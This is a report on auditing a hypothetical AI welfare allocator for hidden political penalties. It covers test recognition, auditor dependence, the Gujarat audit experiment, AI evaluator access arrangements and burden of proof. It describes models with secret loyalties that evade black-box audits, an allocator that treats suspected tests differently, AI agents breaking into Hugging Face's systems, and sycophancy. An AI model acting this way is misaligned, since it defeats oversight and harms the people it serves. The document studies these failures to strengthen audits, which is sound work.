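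How test cases reach the allocator matters for an audit of provision. A score of 0.89 corresponds roughly to recognising 80% of tests while mistaking 20% of ordinary requests for tests. Suppose 10,000 of the allocator's ten million monthly requests come from auditors. At that accuracy, the allocator would classify 8,000 of those requests and about two million ordinary ones as tests. Any special treatment for suspected tests would also apply to about a fifth of the public's requests. A dedicated audit channel removes this protection, because every request that arrives through it is a test.

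### Hidden favouritism that questioning does not find

Auditors can fail even if the system cannot identify them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) examined models that secretly favoured one politician in narrow circumstances and otherwise behaved like ordinary assistants. They tried five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance. One was to ask the model about its loyalties. They repeated the audit with different amounts of prior knowledge.

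| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any technique on any model |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The circumstances in which the loyalty appears | 0% |
| The politician whom the model favours | 17% |

Each rate comes from only 30 responses, so the 17% is five successes, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 34%. The zeros are more convincing because they cover 3,150 responses. An automated auditor that held whole conversations with the models also couldn't reliably distinguish them from ordinary models without knowing the politician.

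When the automated auditor knew both the politician and the circumstances, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 70% of its audits, but it also seemed to appear in 70% of audits of one ordinary model without that loyalty. Lamerton and Roger therefore replaced the politician's name with four others. With the static techniques, the detection rate was 18% for the real name and 4% to 8% for the others. That difference is better evidence of a specific loyalty than the 18% alone.

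An auditor who already suspects that the allocator penalises dissidents starts closer to the bottom row of the table. Her task is also easier in one respect, because she doesn't need the model to reveal anything. She can submit matched cases and count refusals, as with swapping the names. If the penalty applies to most dissidents' requests, she can infer little about her chances from the low detection rates in the table.

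The experiment's results are more relevant if the penalty is narrow. An allocator might penalise only organisers of rent strikes, and only when they ask for repairs. An auditor who suspects a penalty on "dissidents" in general would then know roughly whom it disfavours but not when. If she can think of 50 plausible combinations of group and service, testing each with the 940 matched pairs from the earlier calculation would take 47,000 pairs. That may be feasible on a copy of the model, but hardly through the public route. She should start with the combinations suggested by complaints and receipts. The experiment involved small models and dangerous advice, not welfare decisions, so its exact percentages should not be carried over.

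Inspecting the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each of three training sets were. It gave the highest rating to seven conversations from the first set, five from the second and three from the third. Of those, five, three and one respectively were examples of the hidden loyalty. These numbers are tiny, and they don't show how many such examples got a lower rating, but even one true example would give an auditor something to investigate.

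An allocator's training data would probably be harder to read in this way, because a past decision to refuse a Saturday carer for lack of capacity looks ordinary on its own, unlike a conversation that encourages violence. The auditor would have to run an outcome audit on the caseworkers' decisions that the model learned from.

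## Auditors who depend on the allocator

A dependent auditor is someone whose income, data, tools or safety the allocator can affect. For example, the allocator might pay her income, heat her flat and schedule her mother's carer. She may then write a mild report even if the allocator doesn't recognise her test cases.

An auditor can write a mild report without stating anything false, because every test so far has left her with choices. She must decide how large a gap to tolerate, whether to adjust for the "reliability score", and whether to describe an uncertain gap as "not significant" or "possibly large". If she is nervous, she may make each choice in the allocator's favour and feel each time that she is only being careful.

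### What a frank report could cost her

Suppose her provision is worth 100 a month, and she believes that a frank report carries a 10% chance of losing 30% of it for the next 60 months. Her expected loss is

0.10 × 30 × 60 = 180,

or nearly two months' provision. Nobody has threatened her. The 10% is her own guess, perhaps formed from the same stories that frighten dissidents, and the allocator may never have punished an auditor. If softer wording would cut the chance to 2%, it is worth 144 to her.

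The average also understates her risk. She will probably lose nothing, but she might lose 1,800, which a family without savings may be unable to absorb.

Hope of reward can bias an auditor's report, just as fear can. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn about assessors who rely on regular contracts from one AI company, own its shares, or later take a job there. Their example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud. If an allocator fills most of the good jobs in a country, every ambitious auditor has a reason to please it.

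### Appointment, data, tools and safety

An operator that appoints the auditor may not need to influence her afterwards, because it can choose someone who sincerely believes that political conditioning is rare and that small gaps in provision are noise.

The power to dismiss auditors can also affect the ones who stay. Government Executive notes that Joseph Cuffari, the Inspector General who investigated FEMA, was spared in the mass firings of American inspectors general in 2025. An inspector in that position knows he could be dismissed too, but that doesn't show that Cuffari held back. In March 2026 he told lawmakers that department officials had denied his office information in 11 cases, and his FEMA report criticised Secretary Noem's inaction, although she had left the post by then.

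Whoever controls the data can narrow what a report covers, as when the loss of FEMA's records kept Cuffari from checking other disasters. Readers of an accurate but narrow report may still think that somebody checked everything. An auditor who will need next year's records also has a reason to stay on good terms with the people who supply them.

An allocator could also weaken an audit by limiting the auditor's tools and computing time. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, two of them from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgment they considered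 significantly worse than a human's. If an allocator rationed an auditor's computing time, she might run ten random changes to a model's activations instead of a hundred. Her result would be inconclusive, and the operator could truthfully say it had never refused her anything.

An allocator that schedules carers and repairs can threaten personal safety without any arrest. It can affect whether the auditor's mother is safe at home, and a punitive delay would look like any other. Fear may also silence the auditor's sources before she is afraid herself. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October 2026 for what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues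 were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, an auditor who relies on interviews could learn less after dismissals like these, even if her own job is secure.

### AI auditors from the same source

An AI auditor doesn't depend on the allocator for necessities such as heating, but it may share the allocator's faults if one company builds both from the same base model. A model that learned from caseworkers to treat "lack of capacity" as a good enough reason will probably accept it in another model's letters too. If someone planted a hidden loyalty in the shared training data, both could have it. The company could also change the auditor's behaviour in a routine update.

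Using an auditor from a different developer helps, but it may still share the allocator's weaknesses. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that, by Anthropic's account, both companies' models struggled to some degree with sycophancy. A model that tends to tell users what they want to hear would be a poor auditor.

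An operator of several AI auditors can plant known penalties in test records to measure how often the auditors miss the same ones. If two auditors each miss 20% of the penalties, they will both miss only 4% if their errors are unrelated, but as many as 20% if they fail to detect the same kinds of penalty. Someone other than the allocator's operator should plant the penalties, since that operator could choose ones that every auditor finds.

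### The Gujarat pollution experiment

The most direct evidence on paying auditors differently comes from factories. Since 1996, a court scheme in the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the category of plants later studied, each plant chose and paid a private firm to do it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement for two years in two cities. They randomly put 233 of 473 plants under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

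The old system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly. At that price, some auditors were presumably skipping measurements.

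The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These back-checks were unannounced, and the colleges never audited these plants themselves.
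4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also sent the colleges to plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
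| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

According to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, when the true figure was 59%. The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end them. Auditors under the new system still reported far more readings just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it) than the back-checks found.

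Nine firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. They reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at the others, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest firms. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors cannot psychologically stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. In Gujarat, at least, changing the incentives was enough to change what the same firms reported. However, those firms depended on the plants for fees, while an allocator's auditors may depend on it for their homes.

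Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (95% interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the fall was in water pollution and in the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest threat from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the average effect, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think those extreme readings were genuine, because the same plants had bad records and other high readings.

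The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, but something else could have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and checks alone would not stop plants from rehiring the most lenient firm. The study covered only two years, and the researchers warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

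### If the allocator controlled the central fund

The plants in Gujarat had no control over the central fund, which the researchers financed with money raised for the study. But an allocator might control both the provision under audit and the fund that pays for the audit. In that case, not all four parts of the reform would still work.

| Part of the reform | Would it still work? |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | Partly. The operator could not choose a lenient auditor for a sensitive case, provided that outsiders can verify the draw and the operator doesn't decide who is eligible for it |
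| Flat fee set in advance | Only if the operator can't cut, delay or cancel it |
| Unannounced back-checks | Yes, if the back-checkers live on something else and can find out what people really received |
| Pay for accuracy | Only if someone else defines and measures accuracy. Otherwise it could reward auditors for agreeing with the allocator |

Pay for accuracy is the most dangerous part to leave in place. If the operator also influenced the back-checkers, an auditor's truthful reports would contradict theirs, be counted as errors, and place her in the least accurate quarter. At the Gujarat rates, she would earn a third less than her obedient colleagues.

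Random assignment stops auditors from winning extra work by being more lenient than their competitors. *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited* reports that Nicholas Ryan, one of the four researchers, told Quartz the main lesson was to stop competition among auditors from lowering standards. But if one operator pays all of an allocator's auditors, they share an interest in keeping that operator satisfied, even when they are assigned at random.

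The experiment also relied on a regulator that could hurt the plants. In the year before it began, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. Here, the allocator could instead control the electricity of its auditor, and perhaps of the regulator's staff.

### Who pays and appoints today's AI auditors

Current arrangements for auditing AI companies cover model safety, not welfare decisions. They are still useful evidence about how auditors are paid, appointed and given access, because the companies under review control much of what the auditors need.

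A new Illinois law, SB 315, will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a summary by the law firm McDermott, says the auditor's fee can't depend on the audit's result and the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and publishing the reports, and that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

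Auditors paid a fixed fee this year still hope to be hired again next year. The developer still chooses and pays them, as the plants did in Gujarat's old system, which also looked respectable on paper. Reputation may matter more in Illinois than it did in Gujarat, because reports are published and few firms can do the work. Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, but say recent American history shows that this isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

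CIO Dive reports that California Governor Newsom signed a bill in September 2026, AB 1405, that creates a state registry of AI auditors. According to a digest of the bill from before the signing, published by CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit or retaliate against whistleblowers on their own staff. Auditors who break these rules can be removed from the registry. The job ban is sensible, but an auditor could still apply for a job there the week after she finishes. The registry's independence also depends on who keeps it. If the allocator's operator kept the list, it could choose every auditor by deciding who was on it.

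### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Some AI companies have begun to let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Six METR employees have a desk and company equipment at Anthropic, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly object to redactions it thinks go too far.

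Evaluators with less access can also have less freedom to publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those who hope to move up have a reason to be agreeable, even if nobody at the company suggests it.

METR is funded by donations, and its website says it accepts no compensation for this work, though companies have provided access and tokens, the units of text they use to meter model use. It therefore doesn't depend on the companies for money, but it is exposed to dependence on them for access and tokens. It has still published unwelcome findings. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that a risk report by Anthropic did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November 2026,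 it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, as the company prepared to go public and its chief executive called for the industry to slow down. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates.

These reports show that an evaluator can criticise a company it depends on for access, but they can't show how often evaluators decide not to, because criticism that was never written doesn't appear in them.

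Other arrangements look weaker. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two also run a joint business group. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture seems to fail that condition.

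In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the assessors' team members and can choose which of its staff they speak to. The magazine is not a neutral observer, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

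The right to publish has also been in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Protecting trade secrets is a real concern, but the same information can matter for judging a model's risk. A similar clause in an allocator's audit contract could let the operator block publication of the refusal rates. Welfare criteria are already published, so a welfare operator should need far fewer redactions than an AI laboratory.

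### Auditors who stay silent together

A country can hire many auditors in the hope that one will speak. Suppose ten auditors each discover the same gap, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one report is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

If ten auditors each have a 10% chance of speaking up and decide independently, the chance of at least one report is about 65%. If they all speak or all stay silent together, the chance is only 10%. Doubling the number of auditors raises the chance to 88% if they decide independently, but leaves it at 10% if they act together. Two independent auditors would have a 19% chance of producing a report, which is better than ten who act together.

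Real auditors probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in half the years auditors are frightened and each has a 1% chance of reporting, while in the other half each has a 19% chance. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one report is about 49%, and nearly all of it comes from the calmer years. An allocator would be most likely to go unreported in the years when people had most reason to fear it.

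Auditors can all fall silent without conspiring. They may share a payer or a data supplier, or use the same AI tool and miss the same gap. They may all hear that one colleague lost her flat after a critical report. Visibly punishing one auditor could lower each of the other nine's chance of speaking up from 10% to almost nothing.

Shared funders can link auditors even if the audited company pays none of them. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many AI evaluators belong to one network, with overlapping board members and money from the effective altruism movement, which has funded much of the work on AI risk. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Such overlap doesn't show that any findings are wrong, and it could make evaluators too alarmed as easily as too lenient. But ten organisations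 with the same background should not count as ten independent opinions. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to admit several evaluators at once and let them publish their disagreements, which would at least show whether they differ.

### Money, terms and outside help

A protected fund could offset the auditor's expected loss of 180. Replacing 30% of one auditor's provision for 60 months would cost 1,800, so a fund of 18,000 could cover all ten. The fund has to be irrevocable and held by someone outside the operator's reach, because the auditors could lose it too if the operator could close it or freeze its accounts. Even with a safe fund, there may be no carer to hire, as with the fund for volunteers who speak out.

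Koivula and Tlaie take their model from the German TÜV inspection system. It began after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865, when more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Pooling works partly because the inspectors don't have to keep any single member happy. A country with one allocator has only one party to audit, so the money for audits would have to come from other sources, such as foreign foundations or a tax that goes straight to the audit fund.

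Fixed terms stop the operator from dismissing an auditor halfway through, but she will still think about what happens to her when the term ends. A single long term is safer than several renewable ones, particularly if the fund also pays her pension. Assigning cases at random keeps the operator from steering the most sensitive ones to the auditor with the least time left in her term.

A foreign auditor depends less on the allocator because another country houses and feeds her. She still needs a visa and the allocator's records, and her own government may want an embarrassing result. A rival company has an obvious interest in finding fault, but it may go easy on a competitor that will test it next. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, neither was especially harsh, and Anthropic judged two of OpenAI's reasoning models to be aligned as well as its own or better. Foreign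 and rival auditors are most useful alongside domestic ones, because a finding that both groups agree on is hard to blame on either group's interests.

The auditor also needs computing that the allocator doesn't supply, and how much she needs depends on the method. An old laptop is enough to compare 4,000 receipts with the audit channel's answers, and she can do it on paper if necessary. Examining the activations of a large model takes expensive equipment, which is another reason not to rest the whole audit on that method. If she has to use the operator's machines, she should publish how many tests she planned and how many she managed to run.

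### Receipts and the auditors' own provision

Recipients can also pool their receipts without waiting for an auditor. Detecting a rise in refusals from 2% to 3% takes one receipt from each of 1,750 dissidents, only 3.5% of all known dissidents in the running example. A union could collect these along with its other members' receipts, taking the same precautions against bias and exposure as an auditor.

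These people also depend on the allocator, but each of them risks less than an auditor who signs a report, and the operator can't stop the count by dismissing one person. The weakness is that they may all withdraw at once if they hear that the operator has a copy of the collected records. The union should therefore spread the records among several holders, as with any list of dissidents.

Before anyone relies on the auditors, someone should also audit what the auditors receive. If ten auditors each make one request a month, they will make 120 in a year, of which an impartial allocator would refuse two or three. An alarm set at six refusals would go off by chance about 3% of the time. It would almost certainly catch a refusal rate of 10% but would detect a rate of 3% only about 15% of the time, so this check can find a harsh penalty but will usually miss a mild one. It should also look for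 unusually good treatment, because an auditor whose repairs always come early has a reason not to displease the allocator.

The auditors can publish what they receive from the allocator every month, starting well before their first report. A clean record would give them a reason to lower their estimate of 10%, but it wouldn't guarantee fair treatment later, since the allocator may not have had anything to punish yet. Someone also has to check the auditors' work, and those checkers depend on provision too. The Gujarat researchers used colleges that never competed for the auditors' work, which moved the problem one step away but didn't remove it.

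### Total dependence and partial independence

On one view, no audit of a truly economy-wide allocator can be independent. Every remedy just described depends on something outside the system, such as a foreign bank account, a court that can enforce a fixed term, or a network for sending the receipts. An allocator that supplied everything would supply these too. The doctor who signs the assessment, the union clerk who counts the receipts and the judge who hears the case would all have the same reason to be cautious, so adding more people would leave the chance of a report at 10% or below. The operator would never have to threaten anyone. If a report did appear, the people who needed to act on it would have to weigh the same risks as the auditor who wrote it.

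The opposing view is that an audit can work without an independent auditor, as long as no single act of pressure can silence all of its sources. The Gujarat firms were still paid by plants under the old system while they reported much more truthfully on plants under the new one, so even a partial change in incentives can improve what dependent auditors write. METR has criticised Anthropic even though it needs access to the company's systems. Hashes and receipts also reduce the courage required, because once a set of signed receipts is public, anybody can repeat the count without trusting the person who released it. On this view, the auditors need only one leak that the operator fails to stop.

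The second view has better evidence for systems like today's, in which an auditor who loses one income can usually find another. But that evidence comes from cases where auditors could rely on someone other than the organisation they audited. Gujarat had a separate regulator, and METR has donors. Neither case shows what people do when the organisation they are auditing also provides their home and their mother's care, so neither refutes the first view. The signed receipts are the strongest part of the reply because they work regardless of the auditor's character, but someone still has to release them and someone has to be willing to examine them.

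The disagreement therefore depends on how much remains outside the allocator's control, which people can check in advance. For each source of evidence, they can list who pays for it, who appoints the people involved, who supplies the data and machines, and who could harm those people. If the same operator appears in every source's list, ten auditors provide little more assurance than one. Adding one source whose list doesn't include that operator would then help more than hiring another ten auditors, and it is far easier to arrange before the allocator takes over the last independent supplier than afterwards.

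## Deciding what the evidence shows and what to do about it

Suppose an audit finds that the allocator refuses dissidents more often than comparable people, and that an allocator without political conditioning would produce such a result in only 5% of audits. The probability of political conditioning also depends on how likely it was before the test, so the auditor can't conclude from the 5% figure alone that she can be 95% sure of it.

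### What one positive test is worth

Bayes' rule shows how to update a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose that 5% of allocators like this one penalise dissidents, and that her test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Out of 1,000 such allocators, 50 penalise dissidents and the test flags 40 of them. The other 950 are innocent, but the test flags about 47.5 of those too. The probability that a flagged allocator penalises dissidents is therefore

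40 / (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%.

John Ioannidis made the same point about medical research in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Power matters as well as the starting probability, or prior. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* gives an example in which 10% of the tested hypotheses are true. A positive result is then right 64% of the time with 80% power, but only 40% of the time with 30% power.

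Nobody knows the right prior for an allocator. The auditor can base one on complaints, the operator's past conduct and what the operator would gain, but others may disagree with her choice, so she should publish the result for several priors.

| Prior | After one positive test | After two independent positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

These figures treat all positive results alike, but a result that barely reaches significance is weaker evidence. If any real gap would be the size she planned to detect, a result exactly at the 5% threshold raises a 5% prior to only about 20%. A measured gap three standard errors from zero raises it to about 82%.

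### When a second test adds little

A second positive test raises the probability from 46% to 93% only if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If an independent second test is negative, the probability falls to about 15%. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, cite a survey of reported links between genes and common diseases, in which only six of the 166 links studied at least three times replicated consistently.

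Two tests on the same flawed records can agree without adding much evidence. Suppose clerks have understated ordinary recipients' earlier refusals, so that dissidents wrongly appear to do worse. A regression and a matched comparison will both find the false gap. If the second test repeats a true alarm 95% of the time and a false alarm 90% of the time, its agreement raises the probability of political conditioning only from 46% to 47%.

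*An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on veterinary tests, measures this problem with a number that equals 1 when two tests misdiagnose exactly the same animals and 0 when their errors coincide only by chance. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* says that independence is a reasonable assumption only for tests that rely on different biology, such as a tissue inspection and a test for a microbe's DNA.

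For an allocator, the equivalent is evidence from different sources. A union's receipts and a matched probe through the public route are largely independent. An outcome audit and a replay of cases are less independent when both use the same log, because false inputs could distort both.

### Checking other explanations in order

Even a real gap may have a cause other than politics. The auditor should start with the explanations that are easiest to check and involve the least serious accusation. The following table shows how to distinguish each explanation from the next.

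| Explanations to separate | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|
| Data error or unmeasured need | Original documents and receipts. Correcting the records removes a gap caused by errors, but not one caused by needs that nobody recorded |
| Unmeasured need or regional shortage | Fresh assessments by outside doctors who don't know anyone's politics, and a comparison of neighbours in the same week. A shortage affects neighbours with equal needs alike |
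| Regional shortage or fewer applications | Counts of applications and refusals. A shortage raises refusals per application, while fewer applications reduce how many people receive provision |
| Fewer applications or unintended proxy | Replays of submitted requests. If changing a suspect input changes decisions, application rates cannot be the whole explanation |
| Unintended proxy or deliberate rule | Prompts, design documents, messages and version dates, because both can produce identical decisions |

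Several explanations can be true at once. If comparing neighbours reduces a gap of one percentage point to 0.4 points, the auditor still has to explain the remaining 0.4.

An ordinary explanation may also have a political cause. The operator may have cut the number of carers in an opposition district, much as the Energy Department chose grants by state. Dissidents may have stopped applying because the allocator had refused them before. Even data errors are suspicious if they consistently hurt dissidents and help everyone else.

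The Dutch student finance agency DUO shows how hard the last row can be. It gave larger grants to students who lived away from their parents, and used a risk score to choose whom to check for fraud. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports that the score did not use migration background directly, but rated students as higher risk if they lived near their parents, as students with a migration background tended to do. Distance could plausibly help predict this kind of fraud, so the score alone doesn't show that anyone meant to discriminate.

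The proxy was only part of the problem. Cursor's *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against* reports that the discrimination grew at every stage of the process and that 97% of the students in the resulting court cases had a migration background. An auditor who only replaced the risk score would have left the later stages unchanged.

Intention can also change over time. If the operator learns in June that a proxy is hurting dissidents and keeps it until December without a good reason, the penalty is a choice from June onwards.

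### What a null result is worth

Suppose the auditor submits 300 representative matched probes and finds no difference in any of them. Politics might still change the decision in a small share *p* of cases. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which 300 clean results in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 1%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of cases, for drug trials with no reported harm. It says readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm.

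A limit of 1% offers little reassurance, because the conditioning in the running example changes exactly 1% of dissidents' requests, or about 500 a month. Three hundred clean probes only just rule that out. If politics changed half as many decisions, all 300 probes would still be clean about 22% of the time.

The limit is also higher for any one service. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three applies to subgroups too, so if only 30 of the 300 probes were about housing repairs, the limit for repairs is about 10%. The limit also applies only to the channel she tested, since the allocator can give different answers through an audit channel than through the public one.

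By Bayes' rule, a negative result from an audit with 80% power lowers a 5% prior probability of covert conditioning to about 1.1%. With 20% power, it lowers the probability only to 4.2%, so an operator should not be able to clear itself with a small, low-power audit.

### How disparate-impact law divides the burden of proof

American law has a procedure for rules that look neutral but hurt one group more than another. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes how it works in employment cases:

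1. The claimant shows that the practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice serves a legitimate and important business need.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would meet the need with less disparity.

The claimant does not have to prove discriminatory intent. In the Duke Power case about high school diplomas, Chief Justice Burger wrote for the Supreme Court that a lack of such intent was no excuse. But a gap in outcomes is not enough by itself. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025), courts generally want the gap to be statistically significant and large enough to matter, with evidence that the challenged practice caused it.

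The federal government has been moving away from disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department dropped it for programmes that receive federal money in December 2025 (National Law Review, *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*, 2026), and the Education Department did the same in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department also called the employment guidelines unconstitutional, but its opinion did not change the statute or end private and state-law claims (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026).

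These laws mostly don't protect political opinion, so for an allocator they are a model to copy and not a ready-made claim.

### The case for putting the burden on the operator

The ordinary rule assumes that claimants can get evidence. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, describe a Catch-22 in which claimants need information to justify their request for information. In 21 of the 24 disputes they examined over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence, courts refused to order disclosure. A family with only one refusal letter would be in a similar position.

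The European Court of Justice faced this problem in *Danfoss*, a 1989 case about a pay system that employees could not understand. Dawson quotes the court's reasoning that women could show only a difference in average pay, and could not effectively enforce their rights unless the employer then had to prove that it did not discriminate. When an allocator holds all the records, dissidents can likewise show only a difference in average provision.

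Denmark already applies a similar rule to discrimination at work, including discrimination for political affiliation. The Ministry of Employment's *Consolidation Act on the Prohibition of Differences of Treatment* (2008 translation) requires an employer to prove equal treatment once a worker shows circumstances that suggest discrimination. The act covers jobs, not welfare, but losing food or care can be at least as serious as losing pay.

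The operator can also test alternatives more easily than anyone else. Fagan sees this as a reason to require defendants to look for less discriminatory models, but warns that a defendant who profits from discrimination may search dishonestly. Claimants therefore still need enough access to run their own tests.

### The case against, and the cost of false accusations

An honest operator may be unable to prove that it never considers politics. With a 5% prior probability of guilt, 54% of allocators flagged by a single test are innocent, so treating every flag as proof of guilt would condemn more innocent operators than guilty ones.

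False accusations hurt other people too. Caseworkers may lose their jobs, and recipients may stop speaking out because they fear a penalty that doesn't exist. After a few mistaken accusations, the public may ignore a correct one. Sincere complaints can also be wrong. New York's financial regulator investigated the Apple Card at length after customers complained of discrimination, and in 2021 it found no unlawful discrimination against applicants.

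Another objection is that an allocator's operator might protect itself by recording everyone's politics so that it could balance the refusal rates, which would create the list an audit tries to avoid. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* argues that liability for unequal outcomes similarly pressures employers to discriminate by race.

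These objections are good reasons not to presume guilt, but weaker reasons to let the operator withhold an explanation. How much proof is enough should depend on what happens next. If acting wrongly does harm *a* and failing to act does harm *b*, acting is better when the probability of conditioning exceeds

*a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose leaving a wrongly refused family without a carer does nine times as much harm as sending a carer to a family that the allocator properly refused. Restoring care is then justified when the probability of wrongful refusal is above 10%. If a false public accusation does nine times as much harm as delaying a true one, accusing the operator is justified only when the probability that the accusation is true is above 90%. One positive test gives a probability of 46%, which is too low for an accusation.

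In the running example, the probability that the allocator is penalising dissidents is 46%, but even if it is, the penalty causes only 500 of the 1,500 refusals they receive each month. The probability that politics caused a particular family's refusal is therefore about a third of 46%, or 15%, which is still high enough to justify restoring the family's care.

A fair rule would have two stages. First, credible evidence of a gap in provision would oblige the operator to restore essential provision, hand over the records and give reasons that outsiders can check. Second, a public finding of political conditioning would require independent evidence and the checks on other explanations. If the operator destroyed records it was required to keep, the court should count that against it, because otherwise operators could avoid a finding by destroying the evidence.

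The reasons must be specific. Cen and colleagues describe a Canadian immigration system that let officers pick standard reasons for refusing a visa. One lawyer argued that officers who doubted an applicant's honesty could cite insufficient evidence instead, and so avoid having to contact the applicant. An operator could use "lack of capacity" in the same way unless it also has to produce that week's carer schedules.

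### Restoring provision and paying what people are owed

The operator should restore provision at once, without waiting to establish why the gap arose, to everyone affected, including non-dissidents whom a proxy misidentified. If carers are scarce, it should pay another agency for extra hours, because taking a neighbour's carer would deprive the neighbour of care instead.

It must preserve the evidence the same day. A repair can overwrite the model that caused the penalty, so a court or archive needs copies of the model, prompts, log and messages before any repair begins. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times said it had spent more than 150 hours searching training data on machines OpenAI provided when the saved results on one of them disappeared. Each side blamed the other. An auditor should therefore keep her working files somewhere the operator can't reach.

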